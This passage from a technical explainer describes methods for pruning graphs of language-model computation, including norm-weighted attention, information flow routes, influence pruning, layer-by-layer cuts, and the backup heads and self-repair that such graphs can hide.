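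The remedy is to include that length in the score. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, began by rewriting the output of a head at position $i$ as a sum with one term per token:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head has turned it into a value and applied its output matrix. Each term is exactly what one connection adds to the stream. The norm-weighted score is the length of the term:

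$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Suppose that a head gives a sink a weight of 0.8 and the word "milk" a weight of 0.2. The sink's connection is four times as strong when ranked by attention. But if the sink's transformed vector has length 0.5 and that of "milk" has length 4, the scores are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the sink and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for "milk". A top-1 rule using these scores would draw the line to "milk" instead. The score takes only slightly more compute than the attention weight, since it needs only vectors that the model has already computed and one more matrix multiplication.

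Kobayashi and colleagues tested the score on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives large weights to punctuation and to the special markers it adds to a text, such as the one between two passages, but that changing those weights made no difference to its predictions. The norm-weighted scores explain why. Large weights on the separating marker went with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out and the marker's connections added little. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero.

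The vectors of common words were also shorter than those of rare words, although BERT gave both similar attention weights. An attention graph would therefore overstate how much words like "the" contribute. Most vectors were within about 22% of their head's average length, so the two rankings will often agree for ordinary words. But in the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

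A better test compares the scores with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues did this with a German-to-English translation model, using human annotations of which German word corresponds to each English one. Norm-weighted scores recovered the word pairs more accurately than attention weights did. This supports using norm-weighted scores to find where a head gets its information, but it does not show how much each connection matters to the model's final output.

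The directions of the vectors also matter, because vectors can cancel each other. If the sink's vector in the example points in exactly the opposite direction to that of "milk", the head's output has length 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The sink then halves the effect of "milk", even though its own score is lower. If the head shifted more weight to the sink, the output would shrink to zero at a weight of about 0.89 and then grow in the opposite direction. *Contribution Weights* (2026) makes the same point about real heads, whose output should be shortest when the sink has somewhat less than all of the weight. The effect is milder than in the example, since Mudarisov and colleagues found that sink vectors point only slightly against the others, with a median cosine of −0.1 to −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite).

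Some sinks also contribute substantially to the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. In most of them, sinks within the image received between 29% and 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output. Removing their contribution hardly changed the output's direction. The exception was Gemma 4, a Google model in which some layers can attend only to a limited window of tokens. In those layers, the image sinks had vectors of ordinary length, and removing their contribution greatly changed the output's direction. A tool that automatically hid every sink would therefore remove real information from a graph of Gemma 4. The norm-weighted score can be used without knowing in advance which sinks contribute little.

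### How concentrated attention is

Keeping only a few connections makes sense if most of the attention goes to a few tokens. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) tested this on Meta's Llama 3 8B with 50 texts of 4,000 tokens, made from pieces of Wikipedia articles. For the last token in each text, it counted how many of the 4,000 tokens each head needed to collect 75% of its attention. The heads needed only a small number, especially in deeper layers. Attention was most spread out in the first layer, so a graph that kept 75% of each head's attention would have many more lines there than in the middle of the model.

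These counts include the sink, which makes attention look more selective than it is. A head that puts 60% of its attention on the first token needs only 15 more percentage points to reach 75%. In Mistral 7B, about half of the attention outside the sinks went to the current token and nearby ones, and about 17% went to function words at least 65 tokens back, according to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. A graph that shows only the largest weights is therefore likely to be full of lines to the first token and to nearby tokens, and it may leave out a connection to a relevant word several pages earlier.

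Mudarisov and colleagues also asked whether the connections that a top-k rule selects have anything in common. They multiplied each value vector by its attention weight and measured how close the selected vectors were to their own sum. On texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the vectors with the highest weights were closer to their sum than random sets of the same size, particularly for sets of fewer than 16. But many excluded vectors were just as close, and including the sink made the selected set less distinct. Attention weights therefore carry information about which vectors belong together, but they don't clearly separate the connections worth drawing from the rest.

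The strongest evidence in favour of top-k comes from using it inside the model. In *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, the researchers changed the attention calculation so that each head could use only the k tokens with the highest weights. On standard knowledge and reasoning questions of around 1,000 tokens, Llama models did as well with 10 to 15 tokens per head as with all of them. On harder tests with texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of tokens that a model needed to reach 95% of its normal score depended heavily on the task:

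| Task | Share of tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Finding one hidden sentence | 0.001% |
| Tracking the value of a variable | 0.11% |
| Answering questions | 0.23% |
| Finding several hidden sentences | 0.27% |
| Counting words | 8.87% |

In a text of 100,000 tokens, these shares correspond to anywhere from one connection per head to nearly 9,000, so no fixed k suits both extremes. Word counting depends on many small contributions from throughout the text, and a graph showing only the top three connections would miss nearly all of them.

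Keeping more connections sometimes lowered the model's score. With texts of 131,072 tokens, the model scored 73.6 with the top 128 tokens, 58.5 with the top 8,192, and 73.4 with the top 16,384, compared with 75.2 with full attention. The paper does not explain the drop.

This experiment differs from pruning a graph in two ways. First, after the cut, the model recalculates the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. With the top three of the ten weights at the start of this section, the largest would rise from 0.40 to about 0.56. A pruned drawing shows the original run, in which the hidden connections had their full effect. Second, in the largest experiments, with up to a million tokens, the model processed the whole text with full attention, and the cut applied only while it was generating its answer. By then, the vectors at earlier positions already contained information from all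 of their weak connections. The experiment therefore shows that the last few steps can often work with very few connections, but it provides much less evidence about the millions of connections that built up the text's representation before that.

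## Tracing the strongest connections back from a prediction

A filter can also start at the predicted token and work backwards through the layers, judging each connection partly by whether it carried anything the prediction used. In "Cats like to drink", a head at "like" may give "Cats" a large attention weight in the first layer, but this affects the prediction "milk" only if information from "like" later reaches "drink". Ferrando and Voita published a filter of this kind in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues built a different one for attribution graphs in 2025. A variant from 2026 removes connections layer by layer. The three filters can produce quite different graphs of the same computation.

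### Information flow routes

Every node in Ferrando and Voita's graph is a sum of vectors. The vector after attention, for example, is the carried-over vector plus one vector from each head for each position it draws on. If a node is the sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, each connection's score depends on how close its vector is to that sum:

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0)$$

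The double bars with a small 1 stand for the L1 length, which is the sum of a vector's entries with their signs ignored. The proximity is therefore the amount by which the sum would shrink if $z_j$ were missing, or zero if it would not shrink. Dividing by the total makes the scores at each node add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

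For example, the vectors (3, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1) add up to (4, 2), which has length 6. Without the first vector, the sum would be (1, 1), with length 2, so the proximity is 4. Without the second, the length would be 4, so the proximity is 2. Without the third, the sum would be (5, 1), which still has length 6, so the proximity is 0. The scores are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

The third vector is as long as the second and did change the result, but it scores zero because it points partly against the sum. The formula can also give zero to the main contributor. In the earlier example of an attention sink, "milk" supplied a vector of length 0.8, and the sink cancelled half of it. Removing "milk" would leave the sink's vector, which is as long as the sum, so "milk" would score zero, as would the sink. Such a clean cancellation is unlikely in a real node, which also receives the carried-over vector and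 the output of many other heads, but the score still favours vectors that point in the same direction as the result.

Ferrando and Voita score each head separately, then add the scores of all the heads that connect the same two nodes. They merge the connection that carries a position's information past attention with the position's connection to itself. They don't divide the feed-forward block into smaller parts, so it usually scores higher than any single head. They say a user could set a separate threshold for the block, but they did not try this.

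The search for the graph then works as follows:

1. Start at the top node of the last position, where the model makes its prediction.
2. Keep every connection into that node whose score is above a threshold.
3. Move down to the nodes where the kept connections start, and repeat the second step for each of them until no nodes are left.

Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.04 to draw the routes behind the prediction "Mary" in GPT-2 small, and 0.01 for Llama 2, a larger model from Meta. The scores at a node sum to 1, so the limit of $1/t$ applies again, and at most 24 connections into a node can exceed a threshold of 0.04.

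Every connection in the finished graph leads to the prediction, but its score is only its share of the input to the next node. The search doesn't multiply scores along a path. A connection that supplies 5% of a node, which in turn supplies 5% of the final vector, passes the threshold of 0.04 (4%) even though it accounts for only 0.25% of the final vector. A connection that supplies 3.5% of the final vector directly does not pass, although it contributes 14 times as much. The scoring formula comes from an earlier method, ALTI, which carries scores through the whole model, but Ferrando and Voita adopted only the part that compares neighbouring nodes.

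### Comparison with known circuits

Researchers had already worked out two circuits in GPT-2 small by activation patching, which means running the model on a second, contrasting text, copying some of the internal values from that run into the original run, and seeing whether the prediction changes. One circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be greater than 32.

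Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for both tasks with a threshold of 0.03 and counted how often each head had at least one connection in the graph. The heads from the known circuits were among the most frequent. Several heads that patching had not found also appeared in nearly every graph for the sentences about names. These general-purpose heads were equally active for sentences containing three different names, so they did not appear in the difference between the two sets of routes. Patching had missed them because it finds only what differs between two texts.

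The choice of contrasting text also changed the result for the years. The original study used years ending in 01 as the contrast. The model still has to pick a larger number after 01, and the routes hardly changed. With years ending in 00, the heads that handle "greater than" became less important. Ferrando and Voita take this as a sign that patching is fragile, because the result depends on which contrast someone chooses.

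Their method is also faster than ACDC, an automated patching method, because it needs only one run of the model, whereas ACDC needs a new run for every change it tests. For 50 sentences about names, ACDC took 8 minutes on one graphics processor and their method took 5 seconds.

The comparison shows that the routes include the heads researchers already knew about, in two tasks and one small model. Nothing was switched off, so it can't show that the discarded connections were unimportant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, describes information flow routes as non-causal, because they infer from the similarity of two vectors that one part of the model wrote to another. The benchmark keeps circuits of increasing size, disables the rest of the model, and averages the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so a perfect score is 0. For Llama 3.1, Arora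 and colleagues list scores for the routes from 0.22 to 0.83 depending on the task, with an average of 0.59. The method had to be adapted to the benchmark's definition of a circuit, which may explain part of the difference from a perfect score.

The routes can still show things that attention weights don't. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop in a text often behaves like an attention sink. Its graph is almost a bare vertical line even at a threshold of 0.01, because in most layers the heads and the feed-forward block add little to the vector there. This happens even when the full stop is part of an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

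Tracing each prediction separately also finds parts of the model that are rarely used. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on ordinary web text, so a filter based on average importance would have removed them.

### Adjusting the threshold and searching without one

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) turned the method into an interactive program. It draws the routes for a chosen prediction, and the user can adjust a threshold to show more or fewer connections. Clicking on an attention connection shows the head most responsible for it. The user can then compare that head's attention weights with its contributions, which are often concentrated on fewer tokens. Clicking on a feed-forward block lists the neurons that contributed most, whereas some earlier tools listed the most active ones.

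The control lets a reader see which connections appear just below the current threshold. But the threshold applies to the input of a single node, so a reader can't use it to work out how much of the whole prediction the drawing covers. Tufanov and colleagues tested the program on models with up to 30 billion parameters. The sample configuration limits the user's text to 100 characters, or roughly 20 to 25 tokens of English.

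Yu and Xia (2026) used the same proximity formula without a threshold in *Harmonic Circuit*. They studied two models that write music as text, ChatMusician and the much smaller MuPT, to see how each predicts the chord that resolves a passage. They summed the heads before scoring, then grew each graph from the last position by repeatedly adding the strongest connection leading into any part already in the graph, until every token was included.

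This way of growing the graph includes every token, however weak its best connection. A text of $T$ tokens therefore needs at least $T-1$ connections between positions, so the graph can't stay small as the text gets longer.

The finished graphs contained 1.7% of the connections between positions in ChatMusician and 5.3% in MuPT. These connections carried about 25% and 30% of the total weight, which includes what each position passes to itself. To test the graphs, Yu and Xia set the attention weights of all the selected connections to zero. This made 83% of ChatMusician's correct predictions and 88% of MuPT's wrong, while removing the same number of randomly chosen connections hardly affected accuracy.

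The selected connections were therefore necessary for most of the correct predictions, although random connections are an easy comparison because most of them are weak. The experiment did not test whether the selected connections would be enough by themselves to produce those predictions.

A high score was also a poor guide to a connection's effect. Connections inside a chord symbol made up only 11% of ChatMusician's graphs and 4.5% of MuPT's, but removing them did by far the most damage when Yu and Xia removed equal numbers of connections from each category. Connections that did not involve chord symbols made up 58% and 68% of the graphs, and removing them did about as much damage as removing random connections. More than half of the connections in these heavily pruned graphs may therefore have had little to do with the predicted chord.

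### Influence in an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues score a node by its influence, which accounts for every path from the node to the prediction. They first take the absolute value of each connection and divide it by the total of the absolute values entering the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. In the earlier example, a "Texas" feature received 3 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −0.5 from an error term. The absolute values total 4.5, which gives shares of 67%, 22% and 11%. A negative input therefore keeps a share, whereas the proximity formula tends to give it nothing.

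If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, then $A^2$ holds the strength of every two-step route between two nodes. It multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths. $A^3$ does the same for three steps, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series ends after a finite number of terms because connections only run forwards. A program can therefore compute the whole sum by inverting one matrix. A node's influence is its total in $B$ for the model's candidate outputs, with each output weighted by its probability.

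Pruning then takes two steps. First, the program adds nodes in order of influence, strongest first, as long as their combined influence stays within 80% of the total. Next, it scores each remaining connection by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the strongest connections that together make up 98% of the total score. The second cut is much milder because the first has already removed every connection to or from a discarded node.

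Ameisen and colleagues tested influence by ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring how much the output changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct connection to the output or its activity did. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the second. Influence is therefore a reasonable guide on average, but it can be wrong in individual cases.

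Using absolute values can cause mistakes. If one path from a feature raises the probability of the predicted token and another lowers it by the same amount, the feature has no net effect. Its influence can still be high, because both paths add to it.

*DifFRACT* (2026) also applies the method to an image-generating model, using the same formula and the same order of cuts. Its graphs typically start with about a thousand nodes and 100,000 connections.

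### An example with five nodes

Suppose that nodes A and B feed the output, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. C and D feed A, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and E is the only input to B. Multiplying the shares along each path gives these influences:

| Node | Calculation | Influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.70 | 35% |
| C | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 | 66.5% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.30 | 81.5% |
| E | 1 × 0.3 | 0.30 | 96.5% |
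| D | 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.07 | 100% |

The influences add up to 2.0, and the percentages are shares of that sum. Adding B would take the running total past 80%, so the program keeps only A and C. The route from E through B disappears, although it carried 30% of the output's input.

In Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode, the second step recalculates the shares for the graph it receives. The output's only remaining input is A, and A's only remaining input is C, so both connections have a share of 100% and are kept. The reader sees a single chain from C to A to the output and would need a separate statistic, such as a completeness score, to notice that anything was missing.

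The example also shows that keeping 80% of the influence doesn't mean explaining 80% of the prediction, because the same influence is counted at every node it passes through. The 0.63 that starts at C counts once for C and again as part of A's 0.7. Longer routes therefore take up more of the total. Suppose that E gets all its input from a node F, which gets all of its own from a node G. The route still supplies 30% of the output's input, but it now has four nodes with an influence of 0.3 each, and the sum rises to 2.6. A and C hold only 51% of that, so two of the four nodes would now fit within the 80%, and part of the missing route would be restored only because the route had become longer.

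The result also depends on how each step handles its cutoff. The node step drops the node that would take the total past 80%, but the connection step keeps the connection that reaches 98%, along with any that tie with it. If the node step worked the same way, it would keep both B and E, which are tied, and the missing route would stay in the graph. In a graph with thousands of nodes, one node more or less rarely makes such a difference.

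### How much the choice of threshold matters

Ameisen and colleagues set their thresholds by hand and call them "arbitrary". They were trying to preserve important paths while keeping the graph small enough to interpret. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open version of the method that lets users choose both percentages. Their example uses 80% for nodes and 95% for connections. By default, the program traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability.

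In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each attribution graph with nine combinations of thresholds to measure how much these choices change the graph. The graphs came from short factual prompts on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. On average, two versions of the same graph shared only about a third of their combined connections. The combinations were deliberately dissimilar, often pairing a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for connections, so most users would probably see less variation.

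As a remedy, Parekh suggests keeping only the connections that survive every combination. The resulting graphs were about 40 times smaller than all the versions merged together, but held about 81% of the full graph's total connection strength in Gemma and 89% in Llama. To test whether the remaining nodes mattered, Parekh replaced their activations with values from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the model towards that answer 57% as far as replacing all the nodes from the merged versions did. Replacing an equal number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

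Requiring agreement between settings is a good way to exclude connections that appear only because of one particular threshold, but it can also exclude a weaker route. In the example with five nodes, a cut at 80% keeps A and C, and a cut at 97% keeps A, B, C and E, so only A and C are kept at both.

### Building only part of the graph for long prompts

Computing the full graph before pruning it wastes most of the work on long prompts, because each active feature needs its own backward pass through the model. Ameisen and colleagues use an adaptive method that starts at the outputs and computes their inputs. It estimates each node's influence from the part of the graph found so far, traces back from the most influential unexplored nodes, and then updates the estimates. It stops after exploring a set number of nodes.

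In the five-node example, the program would find A and B first and explore A because of its larger share. It would then find C and D and explore C. If it had to stop there, it would never find E, and B would remain in the graph with no inputs shown. The estimates treat unexplored nodes like error terms, so they at least count B's 30% as unexplained.

Hanna and colleagues provide a similar limit to keep the matrix of connections from becoming too large. The default is 7,500 features, according to the program's PyPI download page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. A text would reach this limit at 32 tokens with Anthropic's average of 235 active features per token, or at 75 tokens with 100 features per token. In longer texts, the limit removes some features before the 80% cut begins.

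### Cutting each pair of layers separately

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed graphs for much longer texts in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, which examines why models fail on standard benchmarks. These benchmarks included tasks for AI agents with prompts that averaged 12,374 tokens. At that length, two neighbouring layers can have more than 76 million connections between them, even with the heads merged.

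Their graph explains why the model gave a wrong token a higher logit than a correct one. They take the difference between the two logits and distribute it backwards through the layers using layer-wise relevance propagation. Each node is a whole vector at one position and layer, as in information flow routes. Its relevance is positive if the node favoured the wrong token and negative if it favoured the correct one. To save time, the program traces back from several nodes at once. For a text of 1,508 tokens and a small model, tracing back from eight at once cut the time from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds.

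Tan and colleagues first discard nodes whose relevance is below 0.01 in either direction. For each pair of layers, they then rank the connections by absolute relevance and keep the strongest until they account for 85% of the total between those layers. Relevance can be much larger in some layers than in others, so a single threshold for the whole model might leave some layers almost empty.

Cutting each pair of layers separately can leave pieces of the graph disconnected, so the last step is to extract the connected subgraph by keeping only the nodes that still have a path to the final prediction. Influence pruning can also disconnect a node, because a node can have more influence than any of the nodes it feeds. For example, a node that acts only through ten others with an influence of 5% each has an influence of 50%. Pruning might remove all ten but keep that node, which would then have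 no path to the output. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode has no step that checks for this.

The layer-by-layer method keeps both main routes in the five-node example. Suppose C, D and E are in one layer and A and B are in the next. A supplies 70% of the output's input, so B is also needed to reach the 85% target. Between the two lower layers, the connections from C and E carry 63% and 30%, which together reach the target without D. The result contains A, B, C and E, and lowering the target to 80% would not change it.

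With a 70% target, however, the connection from A to the output would be enough by itself, so the method would drop the one from B. It would still keep the connection from E to B, because C's 63% is below the target. The last step would then remove E and B, since neither could reach the output. The final graph would contain a single route with 63% of the relevance, although each cut had kept at least 70%.

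Such losses can compound in a deep model. If every cut kept 85% of the relevance and the losses fell on the paths independently, only about 20% would remain on complete paths after ten pairs of layers ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.197$). The real loss is probably smaller, because strong connections often lie on the same paths, but an 85% setting does not guarantee that the graph accounts for 85% of the prediction.

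In one case, a small model had to repeat a request and then give its answer, which should have started with double angle brackets, but it wrote "First" instead. Relevance scores for the input tokens alone did not explain the mistake, since the tokens about brackets strongly favoured the right answer. The graph showed that support for the brackets rose sharply at layer 16, but was then outweighed by several large contributions to "First" in later layers.

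On three of the four benchmarks, though, the scores for the input tokens alone were enough to explain most of the failures. On the fourth, which tested mathematics, many failures remained unexplained even with the graph. Tan and colleagues attribute this to using whole vectors as nodes, since explaining an arithmetic mistake may require tracing individual neurons.

### What the three methods discard

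The table applies each method to the five-node example with its usual settings, treating the shares in the example as the scores.

| Method | What a connection or node has to pass | Nodes kept | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | More than 4% of one node's input | A, B, C, D, E | Many small inputs to the same node |
| Influence pruning | A place in the top 80% of influence across the graph | A, C | Weaker routes |
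| Layer-by-layer cut | A place in the top 85% of relevance between two layers | A, B, C, E | Weak connections in every layer, and whatever they leave stranded |

Information flow routes keep D, which accounts for only 7% of the output's input, because they compare it only with C. They do badly when a node's input is spread across many sources. If A had thirty inputs of about 3.3% each, none would pass the 4% threshold, and the search would stop at A even though A supplies 70% of the output. The layer-by-layer cut would keep most of the thirty. Influence pruning would give each an influence of about 2.3% and rank B and E above all of them.

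The methods also differ in how they treat parts of the model that worked against the prediction. The proximity formula often gives these parts a score of zero, so they may never appear in the information flow routes. The routes are therefore of little use for explaining why a model nearly gave another answer. Influence pruning and the layer-by-layer cut rank by absolute value, so they can keep these parts.

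As with attention weights, when the text gets longer, a fixed threshold keeps the routes fairly small but may show less and less of the computation, while the methods that preserve a percentage of the total have to keep more and more connections.

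## How a weak connection can matter

A connection with a low score supplied little of the next node's input, but removing it could still change the model's prediction. When information is missing from the pruned graph, sometimes the full graph contains it and a lower threshold would bring it back. In other cases, the information is absent or barely visible even before pruning because of how the tool builds the graph. Examples include a backup component that did almost nothing on this text, a feature that did not activate, and the reason a head attended to one word over another.

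### Many small contributions

Suppose a node gets 40% of its input from four connections of 0.1 each and the other 60% from 100 connections of 0.006 each. A threshold of 0.01 hides all 100 of the weaker connections. The drawing shows four lines, and a reader will probably take them as the explanation of the node, though they supply less than half of its input. The ranking is correct, since each visible connection is about 17 times as strong as each hidden one, so the loss comes entirely from the filter. A threshold of 0.005 would show every connection, but the drawing would then have 104 lines into one node.

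Whether the 100 connections matter depends on their signs, which a ranking by size ignores. If 100 contributions of 0.006 all push a feature in the same direction, they add up to 0.6. If each is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the size of their sum will typically be only about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.006 = 0.06$. The gap widens as the text gets longer, because the aligned total grows in proportion to the number of connections, while the random total grows only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 connections, the aligned total would be about 100 times the random one.

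Both patterns occur in real models. In the word-counting test described earlier, a model needed almost 9% of the tokens in a long text, which suggests that contributions add up. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found something closer to cancellation when they switched off single attention heads. They suspect that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer hardly react, and that the other 40% change slightly in ways that largely cancel out.

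A graph can mislead by omitting contributions that aren't tiny. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features track the rough size of the answer and others track its last digit. Neither group can produce 95 alone. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. A graph that omitted either group would still show a tidy path to the answer.

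### A weak link in a strong path

A path stays in the drawing only if every connection along it does. Suppose "Cats" supplies 90% of node A, A supplies 3% of node B, and B supplies 80% of the output. A search that traces back from the output and ignores connections below 4% stops at B, so it never reaches A or "Cats".

Multiplying the shares gives the path only 2.2% of the output, but losing it could still matter. The other 97% of B's input may come from "like to drink" and be the same for any animal. The 3% would then be the only part of B that differs between a sentence about cats and one about horses. A score measures how much a connection supplied. Finding out how much the prediction would change with a different word requires comparing two texts. Here too, a lower threshold would restore the path.

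A weak connection can also determine whether a feature is active at all. In Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, a feature has zero activity unless its input exceeds an activation threshold, and then its activity equals the whole input. If a feature with a threshold of 5 receives 4.9 from one source and 0.2 from another, its activity is 5.1. Without the weaker source, its activity would be zero, and every connection leading out of the feature would vanish too. The weaker source supplies about 4% of the input, but all of the feature's activity depends on it. Even if the graph showed this connection, its label would still be 4%, so a reader would also need to know that the feature was only 0.1 above its threshold.

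The same activation threshold determines whether a feature requires two inputs together or either one alone. If each input supplies 3, the feature switches on only when both are present, but if each supplies 6, either is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first arrangement an AND gate and the second an OR gate, and uses "ADDER gate" for inputs that each add a separate amount. A list of scores doesn't show which of the three arrangements is present.

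Ameisen and colleagues use the term "chain-breaking" for when a missing step prevents a path from being traced further back. Long chains are especially vulnerable. In a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", built with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. If each of the seven steps had a 90% chance of surviving, the whole chain would survive 48% of the time. Their cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain into features in the first layer. On a related prompt about capitals, it shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

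In the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The shorter, cross-layer graph leaves out this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph misdescribes the mechanism.

A step can also be missing because the transcoder never learned the feature. An error term then supplies the input, and because error terms have no inputs of their own, the path cannot be traced back any further. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had caused the refusal. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because the missing features were not in the full graph.

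### Backups that look idle

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. They expected the model to fail, but the lead of "Mary" over "John" in the logits shrank by only 5%.

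Eight other heads had taken over the copying. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mostly copied "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with spare parts.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the later layers changed their direct effect on the predicted token. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from other attention layers, which raised the token's logit more than before. The rest came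 from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair in single heads, using ordinary text and several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found repair in many later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied so much from token to token that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

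Up to about 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from backups. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains has a larger effect on the logits.

A graph drawn from a normal run correctly shows the backups as weak. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the eight backup heads on the same task. Together the backups contributed 0.57 to a lead of 2.57, or about 0.07 each. After the researchers removed the three name movers, the backups contributed 1.68 and the lead was still 2.29. The graph therefore misleads a reader who uses it to predict the effect of removing the name movers. A lower threshold would add eight faint lines for the backups, but nothing would distinguish them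 from other faint lines.

Gong and colleagues prove that a better score of the usual kind can't solve this problem. They construct a case in which a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component have identical activity, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. Their method ablates each candidate head with the name movers in place and again without them, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows.

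This ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the known backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score from the intact model was 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the result to about 0.40, so the method depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does.

However, someone must first identify the main component. The evidence from other circuits is also much weaker. In twelve tests covering four types of mechanism, the ranking agreed with the measured repair eleven times, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

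Methods that prune by experiment can also lose a backup. Suppose either of two connections is enough for the right answer. A program that tests connections one at a time will remove whichever of the two it tests first, because the answer stays the same without it. The other connection is then essential, so the program keeps it, and the graph shows only one of the model's two routes. Methods that estimate effects from gradients may miss both connections, because a tiny change to one has no effect while the other still works.

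Chen and colleagues add the reverse experiment. They start from a run on altered text, in which neither connection carries the right information, and restore one connection at a time. Restoring either brings the answer back, so the program finds both. However, the reverse experiment can miss inputs that only work together. Running both experiments covers both cases and also shows how the connections combine. A connection belongs to an OR gate if only the reverse experiment detects it, an AND gate if only the removal experiment does, and an ADDER gate if both do.

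Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search of four models for the connections that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. After removing the circuit they had found, the researchers ran the same search on the rest of the graph. They did not find a second circuit that could do much of the task in any of the models, although a different search method might have found one.

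It is also disputed whether backups are really idle. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, the researchers turned it down in steps. They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict approximately followed a straight line:

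$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal no longer favours either answer, and −1 when it favours the wrong one. Suppose that a component's own contribution is 0.5 and its slope $\gamma$ is −0.4. In a normal run these two effects largely cancel, so the component contributes only 0.1 and looks unimportant. With the signal gone, it contributes 0.5 because the opposing effect has disappeared, not because the component has switched on.

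Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2's circuit for names also followed the law, all with negative slopes. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation of self-repair was unlikely. The new results seriously challenge that view, but most of them come from one kind of question with a one-word answer. If the explanation holds more widely, many apparently idle backups are components whose effects cancel in the normal run.

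### Contributions that cancel or keep a feature silent

Rushing and Nanda illustrate cancellation with two components. The earlier one adds $x$ to a logit, and the later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, which leaves $0.3x$. A graph that shows only the first contribution overstates the net effect more than threefold.

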